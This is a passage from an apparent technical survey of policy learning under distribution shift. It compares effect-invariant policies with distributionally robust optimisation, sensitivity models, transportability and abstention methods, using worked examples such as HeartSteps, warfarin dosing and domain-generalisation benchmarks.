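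The failure of full invariance is unsurprising, since people differ in how much they walk for many reasons that nobody recorded. The acceptance of five sets is weaker evidence because the effect of a single message is hard to measure in about 160 noisy records per person. The test could have missed some real differences, although it had enough power to reject the sets that included app use.

### Policies for a new person

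To test whether effect-invariance leads to better policies, the researchers held out one person at a time. They ran the Wald test on the other 26, estimated the effects, and chose the set with the largest expected gain for the held-out person's covariates. They compared the resulting policy with one that used all four features and with a coin toss.

The trial was over, so the researchers could not test the policies on the participants. Instead, they fitted a linear model to the held-out person's records and used it to simulate rewards for 1,000 decisions. They measured each policy's average reward relative to never sending a suggestion.

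The effect-invariant policy did slightly better than the others by both the mean and the median. It beat the policy with all four features for 17 of the 27 people. A test that accounts for the size of the differences gave a p-value of 0.008. The count alone is less convincing, because if the two policies were equally good, the effect-invariant one would still win 17 or more comparisons about 12% of the time. Any two training sets share 25 of their 26 people, so the 27 comparisons are not independent and the p-value may overstate the evidence.

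The comparison does not show why the policy did better. A policy with fewer features has fewer coefficients to estimate, and this alone can help when data are noisy. Unlike the warfarin study, the HeartSteps study did not include a method that selects features without testing invariance, which could have shown whether the gain came from invariance or from using fewer features. The simulated rewards also come from a linear model of the same form that the Wald test assumes. The study therefore gives a real case in which effect-invariant sets seem to exist and full invariance fails, but only modest evidence that using these sets improves decisions.

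### Using a few outcomes from the new environment

Relying only on effect-invariant covariates is no longer optimal once some outcomes from the new environment are available, because we can use those outcomes to learn how the action's effect depends on the unstable covariates there. Saengkyongam and colleagues propose keeping the effect learned in training and using the new outcomes only to estimate this remaining dependence.

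They assume that the effect in the new environment is the sum of a part that depends on the covariates in S and a part that depends on the others, written N. Averaged over the other covariates, the effect must equal the one known from training. If it is linear in N, it has to take the form

τ_new(x) = τ_training(xˢ) + θ · (xᴺ − E[Xᴺ | xˢ]).

The term in brackets measures how far a patient's other covariates are from their expected values given the covariates in S. The new outcomes are needed only to estimate θ.

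In the original linear example, X1 has mean zero and is independent of X2, so the effect of action 0 over action 1 at a new hospital is X2 + θX1. At g = −1 the correct θ is −1. If the hospital assigns treatments to 25 patients by coin toss and uses the results to estimate θ, the resulting rule has an expected reward of roughly 0.68 by our calculation, close to the maximum of 0.691. Learning the intercept and both weights from the same 25 patients would give roughly 0.64, and the rule that uses only X2 gives 0.399. The advantage over learning from scratch disappears as the new sample grows, and it becomes a disadvantage if the training effect does not hold at the new hospital.

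The paper does not test this extension experimentally. It suggests a related use in HeartSteps, whose second and third trials used a learning algorithm that starts from a prior belief about the effects. Effects that were stable across earlier participants could inform that belief, but how best to do this is an open question.

### Stable effects when the actions are confounded

The HeartSteps app randomised its messages, but in many data sets the actions depended on something unrecorded. *Outstrumental Variable Regression* (2026) uses invariance across environments to estimate effects from such data. It assumes that the average causal effect of a treatment is linear, with the same coefficients in every environment, while each environment has its own intercept. This is the same split into a stable effect and a shifting level, but for a numerical treatment such as a dose. Hidden variables may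 influence both the treatment and the outcome, so an ordinary regression would generally give the wrong coefficients, even if fitted separately in each environment. The distribution of these hidden variables may also change between environments. The method requires that any treatment value possible in one environment is possible in all of them.

*Doubly robust identification of treatment effects from multiple environments* (2025) is about which covariates to adjust for when estimating an effect. It uses two kinds of invariance, one in how the treatment arises and one in how the outcome arises, and studies cases in which a hidden variable breaks one of them. In simulations with five environments, errors were larger when the method had to rely on the treatment's invariance alone, possibly because adjusting for the causes of the treatment makes the estimate less precise. Both papers estimate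 an effect, but choosing a policy also requires knowing how the effect varies between patients.

### Shifts that remain out of reach

Effect-invariance does not help when the environment changes a hidden variable that determines how well an action works, unless the recorded covariates account for the change. In the warning-note example, the low dose is better than the high dose by 0.7 for carriers of the genetic variant and worse by 0.3 for everyone else. If a share p of patients are carriers, giving everyone the low dose beats giving everyone the high dose by

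0.7p − 0.3(1 − p) = p − 0.3.

With 20% carriers, the high dose is better on average by 0.1, and with 50% carriers, the low dose is better on average by 0.2. A policy that uses no covariates and is learned at hospitals with 20% carriers would give everyone the high dose. At a hospital with 50% carriers, that is still the right dose for the half who are not carriers, but the average reward is 0.2 lower than if everyone received the low dose.

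A test can reveal this problem only if the share of carriers differs between the training hospitals. If it is 20% at all of them, the set with no covariates passes the test, and nothing in the records shows that the low dose is better on average where carriers are more common. Someone has to know that the variant exists and changes the drug's effect, or the new hospital has to collect its own outcomes.

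## Robust policies that do not rely on invariance

Robust policies can rest on assumptions other than invariance. Some methods assume a limit on how far new conditions can be from the training data, some need causal knowledge or extra records, and some avoid committing to an action when the evidence is weak.

### Divergence balls

Distributionally robust optimisation chooses the policy with the best worst-case value over all distributions within a stated distance ρ of the training distribution P. This set is called a ball of radius ρ. A common distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of a distribution Q from P, which is the average under Q of log(Q/P). It is zero only if the two distributions are the same.

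Mandal (2026), in *Distributionally-Robust Policy Learning with Observational Data*, studies this approach for a choice between treating and not treating. Let τ(x) be the effect of treatment for patients with covariates x, and π(x) the probability of treating them. The objective is

max over π of min over Q within distance ρ of P of E_Q[(2π(X) − 1)τ(X)].

A treated patient contributes τ and an untreated patient −τ, so a coin toss scores zero.

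For example, suppose a treatment has an effect of 1 for young patients and −1 for old ones, 25% of the training patients are old, and a ward must treat all its patients alike. Treating everyone scores 0.5 on the training data. A KL ball with ρ = 0.1 includes populations in which up to 46% of patients are old, so the worst-case score for treating everyone is about 0.09. Above ρ = 0.144, the ball includes populations with a majority of old patients, and the coin toss has the highest worst-case score.

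The inner minimum ranges over infinitely many distributions, but we can replace it with a search over one number. Let G be the contribution (2π(X) − 1)τ(X), and imagine an opponent who picks Q and pays a price λ for each unit of divergence. The opponent's best choice is to multiply each patient's weight by a factor proportional to exp(−G/λ), so that patients whom the policy harms count more. Substituting this choice gives the dual form of the minimum:

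max over λ > 0 of { −λ log E_P[exp(−G/λ)] − λρ }.

In the ward example with ρ = 0.1, the best λ is about 2.16, and the formula gives the same 0.09. Mandal uses a version of this dual that also covers other divergences.

Mandal's main guarantee is a bound on regret, the gap between the learned policy's worst-case score and the best one that the allowed policies can reach. The regret shrinks roughly as √(d/n), where n is the number of records and d is the number of adjustable coefficients in the policy. The estimates of the outcomes and treatment probabilities may converge more slowly, as long as the product of their errors shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n. For a KL ball, the bound contains the factor exp(ρ), which is 1.5 at ρ = 0.4 but 148 at ρ = 5, so protection against large shifts requires far more data.

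A second algorithm learns faster when few patients have effects close to zero. It estimates λ on separate records, because reusing the same records creates a bias of order 1/√n. If the share of patients with an effect smaller than t is at most proportional to t, its regret shrinks roughly as n^(−2/3).

This ball covers only changes in the covariates, since τ stays fixed. As with any covariate shift, robust and ordinary learning have the same target if the policy can choose an action separately for each x. The targets differ only when the policy has to be simpler, as in the ward. Mandal's faster rate assumes that the allowed policies include the rule that treats exactly the patients with a positive effect, so it is a rate for learning a policy that is already robust to covariate shift.

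Mandal's experiment nevertheless tests a different kind of shift. It uses simulated data modelled on GAIN, a Californian job-training programme for welfare recipients. People with more education benefit more from the programme in the three training counties, but less in the three test counties. The policies are small decision trees. A version of the method that maximises the average score among the worst-off 30% of people did significantly better than ordinary learning in test counties such as Alameda and Butte.

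The guarantee cannot explain this success, because the ball does not contain a change in τ. The robust methods based on this average and on the KL ball also outperformed ordinary learning in the training counties, where ordinary learning should do better if it has enough data. Part of the gain may therefore come from steadier estimates in small samples. We calculate from the printed coefficients that training everyone would still raise employment by roughly 1 to 3 percentage points in each test county, so a policy could also gain there by relying less on education.

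### Distance does not measure harm

In the linear example, the covariates have the same distribution at g = 1 and g = −1, so a ball of covariate distributions cannot represent this change in g at any radius.

A ball can also allow the reward distribution to change. Given the covariates and the action, the expected reward differs by |X1| between the two hospitals, and the variance is 1.5 at both. For normal distributions with equal variance, the KL divergence is the squared difference in means divided by twice the variance. The average of X1² is 2, so the divergence is 2/(2 × 1.5) = 2/3. The next table lists other hospitals with their divergence from the training hospital (g = 1, mean X2 of 0) and the value of the sum rule, which chooses action 0 when X1 + X2 is positive.

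| New hospital | Divergence | Value of the sum rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| g = 0 | 0.20 | 0.282 |
| g = 2 | 0.32 | 0.814 |
| g = 1, mean of X2 is 1 | 0.50 | 0.803 |
| g = −1 | 0.67 | −0.230 |
| g = 3 | 1.35 | 0.842 |

A ball with a radius below 2/3 does not include the hospital with g = −1. The hospital with g = 3 is twice as far from the ball's center, although the sum rule does better there than in training.

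The sum rule remains the best policy at every radius, so a larger ball does not solve the problem. Given the covariates, the rewards of both treatments are normal with the same variance, so the treatment with the higher mean also has the better worst case. At a radius of 2/3, the worst-case value is −0.83 for the sum rule and −1.27 for the rule that uses only X2. The order is reversed in the hospital with g = −1, where the sum rule has a value of −0.230 and the X2 rule has a value of 0.399.

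These worst cases are also lower than any value possible in the linear model when only g changes, where the sum rule's value never falls below −0.798 and the X2 rule's is always 0.399. The opponent lowers the reward by making bad outcomes more common among all patients, which takes less divergence than reversing the meaning of X1. This lowers the X2 rule's value more because its rewards vary more.

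Using environment labels makes the ball more relevant. Mandal also describes a version in which each labelled group keeps its own distribution and only the groups' shares can change. Suppose 90% of the training data come from a hospital with g = 1 and 10% from one with g = −1. Pooled learning on this mixture did harm at the second hospital. A ball with a radius of at least 0.51 includes an even split, and the X2 rule is then the best robust policy, for the same reason as when the class contained only these two hospitals. But if the training hospitals have g = 1 and g = 2, g is positive in every mixture, and the method can return the sum rule, which does harm at g = −1.

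### Bounds on hidden confounding in the records

Robust methods can also address confounding in the training data, as when doctors chose treatments using signs that they never recorded. The marginal sensitivity model assumes a limit on how much such hidden variables affected the choice. Let e(x) be the share of patients with covariates x who received the treatment, and e(x, u) the share among those who also have the hidden value u. The model assumes that the odds e(x, u)/(1 − e(x, u)) are between 1/Λ and Λ times the odds e(x)/(1 − e(x)). If Λ = 1, hidden variables did not affect the choice.

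*Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses formulas for the worst average outcome compatible with the records and a given Λ. Patients who received the treatment contribute their recorded outcomes. For patients who did not, the formula reweights the recipients' outcomes so that the lowest ones have weight Λ and the rest have weight 1/Λ. At Λ = 2, the lowest third of outcomes counts double and the other two-thirds count half. Giving the extra weight to the highest outcomes instead produces the best possible average.

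For example, the doctors described earlier recognise carriers and give the low dose to 90% of them and to 10% of other patients. If each reward is either 0 or 1, the bounds are as follows.

| Λ | Low dose for everyone | High dose for everyone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 0.61 to 0.86 | 0.73 to 0.81 |
| 25.6 | 0.22 to 0.94 | 0.59 to 0.84 |
| True value | 0.58 | 0.68 |

The true values lie outside the bounds for Λ = 2 because the doctors' hidden knowledge influenced the dose much more than Λ = 2 allows. Overall, 26% of patients received the low dose, which corresponds to odds of 0.35. Among carriers the odds were 9, so the model holds only if Λ is at least 25.6.

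Jin and colleagues derive two policies from such bounds. The first picks the treatment with the better worst case, which is the high dose here for every Λ above 1. That choice is correct, but this is partly incidental, because more patients received the high dose and so less about it is unknown. The second policy departs from a default only if the alternative's worst case is better than the default's best case. In the example, it keeps whichever dose is the default.

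An earlier method for the same model required precise estimates of the treatment probabilities and used looser bounds, which made its policies too cautious. Jin and colleagues' method has regret guarantees even when its machine-learning estimates converge more slowly, as long as their errors shrink faster than n^(−1/4). It also works with standard software for learning policy trees.

They applied the method to two American programmes. In a study of job training, ordinary policy learning recommended training nearly everyone. As Λ rose, the robust method became more selective and favoured people with more education but lower previous earnings. For Head Start, a preschool programme, ordinary learning recommended enrolling no children, while the robust method gave priority to children from families with lower incomes and less educated mothers. Nobody knows the right policy in either case, so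 the results show how strongly the recommendation depends on Λ, but not whether the robust policies are better.

The user has to choose Λ, since it cannot be estimated from the records. Jin and colleagues suggest leaving out each recorded covariate in turn and measuring how much the estimated treatment odds change, to gauge roughly how strong an unrecorded variable might be. The job-training study also randomised eligibility, which gave Jin and colleagues a separate bound on the effect. They used the smallest Λ for which the model's lower bound was no higher than the bound from randomisation.

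The method does not protect against a change of environment. In the linear example, the logging policy uses only recorded covariates, so Λ is 1 and the bounds shrink to a single number. A learner with data from g = 1 would return the sum rule.

### Combining data for a known target

A survey of how common the variant is could be enough to find the better dose at a hospital with more carriers than the training hospitals, a case that neither kind of invariance can handle. Liao, Ren and Yang (2026) develop this idea in *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* by combining data sets that each match the new environment in a different respect.

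Let W be an additional variable that the action does not influence, such as the genetic variant. One source of data has the same expected reward as the new environment given the covariates, the action and W, but W may be distributed differently there. A second source has the same distribution of W given the covariates, but its rewards may differ. The expected reward in the new environment is then

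E_new[R | x, a] = Σ_w E₁[R | x, w, a] · P₂(w | x),

where the subscripts mark the two sources.

In the dosing example, the first source could be a research hospital that tested every patient for the variant. Its records show the expected reward of each dose for carriers and for others (0.9 and 0.5 for the low dose). The second source is a survey that finds 50% carriers in the new population. The formula gives 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.70 for the low dose and 0.50 for the high dose. The new hospital should therefore use the low dose, even if it does not test its patients and has no outcome data of its own.

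W can also be a variable on the path from the action to the reward, such as the amount of the drug in the blood. The second source must then give the distribution of W after each possible action.

This method looks for a policy for a specific target, not one that is safe everywhere. It requires knowing which mechanisms each source shares with the target, usually in the form of a causal graph with selection nodes like those in Pearl and Bareinboim's work. If the research hospital used a different formulation of the drug, the formula would give a wrong answer, and we could not detect the mistake from the data described here.

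Liao and colleagues also allow hidden variables to have influenced the recorded actions, but this requires further variables, such as instruments, which affect the action and influence the outcome only through it. Shao (2025), in the thesis *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, gives the example of airline tickets. Prices and sales both rise in the holiday season, so a learner might conclude that higher prices increase sales. Fuel costs also change prices but do not affect how many people want to travel, so the learner can use the resulting price changes to find the true effect of price.

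With such variables, Liao and colleagues express the unknown rewards as the solution to a system of equations and estimate it from the combined data. They then choose the policy with the highest worst-case value across the estimates consistent with the data. For simple linear models, the loss from using finite data shrinks as one over the square root of the number of records. They report that numerical experiments support the method. The approach is most useful when someone can explain why each source matches the target, which requires more causal knowledge than testing for invariance.

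### Ranges for uncertain mechanisms

Sometimes people know which variables influence which, but not how strongly. For example, doctors know that high cholesterol raises the risk of heart disease, but the size of the effect may vary between populations. For such cases, Avery, Pendse and Jensen (2025), in *Evaluating and Learning Robust Bandit Policies Under Uncertain Causal Mechanisms*, replace the ball of distributions with a range for each uncertain part of a structural causal model.

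The method starts from a causal graph and tests which variables' mechanisms differ between groups of data, such as cities. For each of these variables, it fits a linear equation in every group and uses the smallest and largest coefficients as limits. An optimisation program then finds the combination of coefficients within these limits that gives the lowest reward, and the policy maximises the reward under that combination.

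Such a set can be much smaller than a divergence ball, because it includes only changes in mechanisms that seem to vary. But it requires knowing the causes of every uncertain variable. This requirement fails in the linear example, because the unrecorded trait U causes the uncertain variable X1. Avery and colleagues call it their strongest assumption and consider it reasonable in fields with a lot of background knowledge, such as medicine.

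The order of the last two steps matters too. Avery and colleagues find the worst mechanisms before choosing a policy, on the grounds that actions do not affect which mechanisms are worst. In the linear example, actions do affect this, because for a patient with a positive X1, a lower expected value of U makes action 0 worse and action 1 better. If we fixed g = −1 in advance as the worst case and chose the best rule for it, that rule's value at g = 1 would be −0.230.

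In simulations, Avery and colleagues' estimates of worst-case rewards were more accurate than those from KL balls, especially when the mechanisms were very uncertain. One of the two KL methods found no policy on the main simulated data. The other found policies, but they varied more between runs.

They also used data from a Michigan experiment that tried several ways of encouraging people to vote in the 2006 primary election. They trained on five cities and took the worst case from other cities. Their method again estimated the worst-case reward more accurately, but its policies were no better than those from KL balls and were slightly worse at some sample sizes. Avery and colleagues explain that many uncertain mechanisms change how much reward a policy earns without changing which action is best. The evidence for their method is therefore stronger for evaluating policies than for learning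 them.

### Declining to choose

A policy can also decline to choose when its choice might be wrong. In *Policy Learning with Abstention*, Sawarni, Jin and colleagues (2026) study policies that can treat, not treat, or abstain. Abstaining earns the average reward of the two options plus a small bonus p, which represents the benefit of leaving the case to an expert or a safe default.

The algorithm finds the best policy on half of the data and collects all policies that perform almost as well. For each of these, it creates a version that abstains wherever that policy disagrees with the best one. It then picks the version that performs best on the other half. When the bonus for abstaining is counted, the regret shrinks roughly as 1/n, whereas ordinary policy learning generally reaches only 1/√n. The regret bound is inversely proportional to the bonus p, so a smaller bonus requires more data.

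Sawarni and colleagues prove that abstention is equivalent to a form of robustness. Suppose the outcomes of the two options can shift by a total of α, measured by the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance that outcomes have to move to turn one distribution into another. For policies that treat, don't treat or toss a fair coin, they show that

worst-case value = (value with bonus α/2) − α,

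where tossing a coin counts as abstaining.

An opponent who can shift rewards by a total of α can lower the expected reward by α if the policy always picks the same option, but only by α/2 if it tosses a coin, because each option then counts only half. This difference of α/2 is the bonus. The equality is exact only if the limit α applies separately to each kind of patient. If α limited only the average shift across patients, the opponent could leave rewards unchanged for patients who get a coin toss and lower them further for the others.

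The best robust policy therefore chooses an option outright only if the estimated difference between the two options is larger than α. In the linear example with training data from g = 1, this difference is X1 + X2. With α = 2, the policy follows the sum rule when X1 + X2 is above 2 or below −2 and tosses a coin for the remaining 75% of patients. Its value is 0.35 at g = 1 and −0.12 at g = −1, so it halves both the harm and the benefit of the sum rule. No fixed α is large enough for the change between these hospitals, because the expected reward of each action changes by |X1|, which has no upper limit.

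Abstention can also help improve on current practice. Sawarni and colleagues use the existing policy wherever the learned policy abstains, then test on separate data whether this combined policy is better than the existing one. If the test isn't convincing, they keep the existing policy. In simulations, the method adopted a worse policy in at most 5% of runs, as intended. With at least 1,000 records, it found improvements more often than the alternatives, but with 500 or fewer, testing the ordinary learned policy worked better. The theorems for invariant policies don't compare a new policy with the existing one, as this test does, but the test certifies an improvement only for conditions like those in the data.

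### Matching the method to what is known

Each method converts a different kind of prior knowledge into protection, so a stronger-sounding guarantee is not necessarily more useful.

| Prior knowledge | Suitable method | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The mix of patients may change by a limited amount, and the policy has to be simple | Ball of covariate distributions | Lower average reward, and a radius to choose |
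| New places resemble mixtures of the training hospitals | Ball of group shares | No protection outside these mixtures |
| Hidden information had a limited influence on past treatment choices | Marginal sensitivity model | Wide bounds if Λ is large |
| Each source is known to share certain mechanisms with one target | Transportability | A causal graph and suitable extra data |
| The causal graph and the ranges of its coefficients are known | Uncertain mechanisms | Errors if the graph or ranges are wrong |
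| Expected outcomes may drift slightly | Abstention | No decision in close cases |
| Some covariates keep the same relation to the reward, while others may change without limit | Invariant policy | Loss of the information in unstable covariates |

Some of these methods can be combined with an invariant set. Given the values of the covariates in such a set, the expected reward of each action is the same in every environment, so only the distribution of these covariates can change, and a ball of covariate distributions covers this kind of change. If doctors need a short decision tree that uses only age and weight, and these two covariates form an invariant set, they could use the ball to choose the tree. The theorem for invariant sets does not cover policies restricted to short trees.

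The marginal sensitivity model is harder to combine with invariance because hidden influences on past treatment choices can differ between hospitals. These differences may make an invariant set look unstable or hide real instability. Bounding the reward at each hospital would not fix the invariance test, since wide bounds can overlap even if the true rewards differ.

The most direct way to combine the rules is to use the invariant rule by default and abstain from it in close cases. In the linear example, we can follow the sum rule if X1 + X2 is further from zero than α and otherwise choose based on X2. The table shows our calculations comparing this policy with one that tosses a coin in close cases.

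| α | Patients who get the default | Coin toss as default: g = 1 | Coin toss as default: g = −1 | X2 rule as default: g = 1 | X2 rule as default: g = −1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0% | 0.69 | −0.23 | 0.69 | −0.23 |
| 1 | 44% | 0.58 | −0.19 | 0.61 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 75% | 0.35 | −0.12 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 92% | 0.15 | −0.05 | 0.42 | 0.37 |
| no limit | 100% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

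With α = 2, the combined rule earns 0.08 more than the purely invariant rule at g = 1 and 0.11 less at g = −1. A hospital that considers g = −1 unlikely but possible might accept this tradeoff. The combined rule has no guarantee for extreme values of g, because the sum rule then determines the action for most patients.

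## Tests of invariance on prediction and control tasks

Giving up unstable covariates is worthwhile only if relations that were stable in training stay useful in new environments. The warfarin study could not show whether they do, because all its methods did about equally well on the unaltered records. Researchers have tested the idea more widely on prediction, where every record contains the correct answer, and on control tasks, where a system takes many actions in a row.

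### Sixteen prediction tasks

Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, compared models that use only causes of the target with models that use every available feature. They used 16 classification tasks, such as predicting whether someone has diabetes, is unemployed or voted. The data for each task come from several environments. In the income task, for example, the environments are regions of the United States, and they trained the models on other regions and tested them on New England.

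The features were sorted using published research and, for hospital data, a doctor's advice. A feature counted as causal if it almost certainly influences the target and it is hard to argue that the target influences it. The arguably causal set contains the causal features, plus those that plausibly influence the target and those that influence it but may also be influenced by it. Features that the target influences are anti-causal. The diabetes task has 25 features. Four are causal (sex, education, marital status and former smoking), and the arguably causal set of 17 adds features such as obesity and diet. Six, including high blood pressure, are anti-causal.

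The main experiments used about 42,000 trained models, including boosted decision trees and neural networks. In all 16 tasks, the models with all features had the highest accuracy in both the training environments and the new one, up to statistical error. In seven tasks, the models with only causal features did little more than predict the most common answer.

The size of the advantage varied by task. In the diabetes task, all feature sets have similar plotted accuracies, about 87–88% in the training environments and 82–84% in the new one. In the income task, accuracies in the new environment range from about 60% to 80%.

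Using only causal features did not make accuracy more stable either. In seven tasks, accuracy dropped significantly less between the training environments and the new one with all features than with only causal features. The causal features had the smaller drop only in predicting hospital deaths, where the model using them always predicted the most common answer. In all five tasks with anti-causal features, adding these to the causal features improved accuracy in the new environment.

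Methods that search for stable features automatically did not help. Peters and colleagues' procedure, which returns the predictors common to all accepted sets, found causes in only one of the six tasks where the researchers ran it. On similar data, *Invariant Causal Set Covering Machines* (2023) reports that adding an invariance test to a rule-based classifier led it to select more causal features in four of six datasets. An invariance test can therefore help a method select causal features, but Nastl and Hardt's results give little reason to expect that this will improve its predictions.

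### How far the result applies to policies

We can think of a classifier as a one-step policy whose action is a guess and whose reward is 1 if the guess is correct and 0 otherwise. The finding that using all features gives better predictions is therefore relevant to policies, but classification differs from other policy problems in several ways.

The covariates in a bandit exist before the reward, so the benefit of anti-causal features (features caused by the outcome) has no direct counterpart in the theory of invariant policies.

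Second, predicting an outcome is different from choosing an action that improves it. For example, general fitness can predict recovery well without affecting which of two treatments is better.

Nastl and Hardt describe a case in which this distinction matters. Researchers had built a model to predict deaths from pneumonia and identify patients who could safely be treated at home. In the hospital records, patients with asthma had a lower risk of death because hospitals sent them to intensive care. Treating them at home because of their low predicted risk would remove the care that made the risk low. For a policy learner, the action would be where to treat the patient, but it could not learn the effect of home treatment from these records because they included only hospital patients.

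Third, the study tested causal features, but an invariant set can include features that are not causes and may have to exclude some causes. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence against using only causes than against using an invariant set. It also measures accuracy in one new environment per task rather than worst-case accuracy over many.

One robustness check comes closer to testing invariance. For each task, the researchers drew 500 random subsets of the features and checked whether any did significantly better than the full set in the new environment. If a single feature seriously hurt performance there, subsets without it should have done better. Subsets did significantly better in only one task, predicting whether a student solves a problem in an online learning program, where the environments are schools. All of those subsets lacked the feature that records which skill the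 problem tests, such as rounding.

The tested skill clearly influences whether a student succeeds, so the unstable feature here was a cause of the outcome. Nastl and Hardt leave the reason for the instability open. Schools may have taught different skills, so the same problem was easy at one school and hard at another. The teaching would then be a hidden variable that changes between environments. This resembles the case in which a strongly non-invariant covariate is a cause of the reward.

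### Objections to the comparison

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) replied directly to Nastl and Hardt in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*. They examined the three tasks where using all features had the largest advantage, with Nastl and Hardt's own plots of how much each feature's relation to the target changes between environments. This relation changed most for many of the features labelled causal, including race and place of birth in the income task, and little or not at all for many of the other features.

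The reply attributes the result to either wrong labels or hidden variables that confound the causal features with the target. In either case, models with all features had the advantage of stable non-causal features, which a learner restricted to causes has to ignore, so the comparison did not test stable features against unstable ones.

Nastl and Hardt anticipated errors in the labels, so they removed each feature from the causal set in turn and added individual features to the arguably causal set. Their conclusion held, apart from the exception in the school task. This check covers single errors but not a hidden variable that affects many features at once. They also acknowledge that the features may be confounded, and argue that their results challenge the theory's assumptions, not its logic. If experts cannot identify stable causes in 16 ordinary datasets, a hospital may not be able to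 either.

Another objection is that the environments may be too similar. In these tasks, the feature set that was most accurate in the training environments was also most accurate in the new one. A method cannot score better on such a benchmark by giving up an informative but unstable feature, because no such feature does enough harm. Machlanski and colleagues make the related point that a small shift may not cancel the advantage of a non-causal feature. But most of the tasks come from a collection that researchers built to study real shifts. Harmful reversals are hard to find there, which suggests they may be uncommon in data of this type.

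Nastl and Hardt explain their result by arguing that if the environments are positive reweightings of one another, the best classifier in one is the best in all. This holds if the weights depend only on the features, in which case it agrees with the theorem that pooled learning is optimal when all covariates together are invariant. It fails if the weights also depend on the target. In the linear example, reweighting the distribution at g = 1 gives the one at g = −1, yet the best rule changes.

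### How large the shift has to be

Machlanski and colleagues illustrate the role of the shift with simulated data:

y = ax + s(b · r) + noise,

where x is the causal feature, r is a list of other features, and s is 1 in training. At s = 1 in the new environment, the model with all features predicts better. At s = −1, the model that uses only x does.

We can calculate where the order changes if x and r are independent. Let v be the variance of b · r. The mean squared error is then 1 + (s − 1)²v with all features and 1 + s²v with x alone, so they are equal at s = 1/2. The relation does not have to reverse before dropping r helps. It only has to lose more than half its strength. (As printed, the formula makes r a cause of y with a changing effect, so the simulation is really about unstable features, not non-causal ones.)

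*How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with one stable and one unstable symptom. A disease score is the sum of two causes and a noise term, and each of two symptoms equals the score plus its own noise. All noise terms have variance 1. In the new environment, both causes and the first symptom shift upward by t, while the second symptom keeps its relation to the score.

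A model with all features gives each symptom a weight of 1/3, so the shift in the first symptom adds t/3 to the error of every prediction, and the mean squared error is 1/3 + t²/9. A model without the first symptom has a mean squared error of 1/2 for every t, and a model with only the causes has one of 1.

The table also includes our calculation for a similar shift in the linear bandit. We apply the sum rule, trained at g = 1, to a hospital where g is still 1 but every X1 reading is higher by t. Its value there is 0.691 × exp(−t²/6).

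| Shift t | Prediction error, all features | Prediction error, without the unstable symptom | Policy value, sum rule | Policy value, X2 rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 1.33 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 3.11 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.40 |

Dropping the unstable symptom improves the predictions once t exceeds √(3/2), or about 1.22. Dropping the stable symptom as well, leaving only the causes, is better than using all features once t exceeds about 2.45, a much larger shift. For the policy, the break-even point is about 1.82.

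As t grows, the prediction error grows without limit, but the policy's value falls only to zero. When t is very large, the sum rule gives everyone action 0, which is no worse than a coin toss. A policy does worse than that only if the shift makes it systematically choose the wrong action, as when g changes sign. Large prediction errors in a new environment are therefore a sign that a policy may lose reward, but they do not measure how much.

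### Gene experiments with strong interventions

Rojas-Carulla and colleagues found that invariance did help prediction in one case, using data on gene activity. The shifts came from experiments that directly altered a gene's activity. In one group of 39 problems, the altered gene was a cause of the target gene, and the predictors remained useful. In the other group, the altered gene was strongly correlated with the target but did not cause it, so the intervention broke the relation between them. In this second group, predictions from an invariant subset made less severe mistakes than pooled predictions.

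The researchers chose the second group to be difficult, so it does not show how often such cases arise. In those problems, even predicting the average without using any genes worked comparatively well, which shows how much a correlation that no longer holds can hurt predictions. The result supports the reasoning behind invariant policies, because an unstable covariate such as X1 is also correlated with the outcome without causing it. But the test involved predicting gene activity, not choosing actions.

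### Invariant Policy Optimization

The experiments described so far select features from a given list. Sonar and colleagues developed Invariant Policy Optimization, a method for control tasks that can instead learn a representation, a set of new quantities computed from everything the system observes. The method aims to find a representation on which one policy is optimal in all training environments.

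The method treats training as a game with one player per environment. Each player has its own policy, and the system acts according to the average of these policies. The players take turns, each adjusting its policy to increase the average policy's reward in its environment. Under technical assumptions, the stable outcomes of this game, in which no player can gain by changing its policy alone, correspond to invariant policies.

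The representation can be learned along with the policies or left as the raw observations. Sonar and colleagues found no significant benefit from updating it. They used raw observations for the grid-world and door tasks, so the improvements on those tasks come from the game rather than a learned representation.

The first test is linear-quadratic control, in which a policy has to keep a set of numbers close to zero without using large actions. The policy observes 1,000 distractors and 20 numbers that fully describe the state. The distractors also depend on the state, but differently in each environment. The table gives the average cost in a new environment (lower is better).

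| Method | 2 training environments | 5 | 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training on pooled environments | 97.7 | 78.6 | 68.8 |
| Pooled training with an extra layer | 86.2 | 64.5 | 51.4 |
| Invariant Policy Optimization, raw observations | 78.8 | 52.3 | 43.2 |
| Invariant Policy Optimization, learned representation | 71.3 | 53.9 | 45.3 |
| Best possible | 32.1 | 32.1 | 32.1 |

Compared with ordinary training, the version of the new method with raw observations removed 29% of the avoidable cost with two environments and 70% with ten. The advantage depends on the task. With only 100 distractors and five environments, pooled training with an extra layer had a cost of 36.3, lower than either version of the new method.

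The invariance condition alone cannot explain the gains. By our count, with fewer than 51 training environments, a policy that uses the distractors can be optimal in all of them, because there are more weights to choose than conditions to satisfy. Such a policy meets the definition of invariance but fails in a new environment. The lower costs must therefore depend on which of the many policies that meet the definition the training procedure reaches. This would also explain why the extra layer helps even though it does not use environment labels.

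Like X1 in the linear bandit, the distractors change meaning between environments. But the other 20 numbers contain everything the policy needs, so ignoring the distractors loses no useful information. In the bandit, ignoring X1 means giving up information about a hidden trait. The control task therefore tests whether a method can ignore useless covariates, but not whether ignoring useful ones is worth the lost information.

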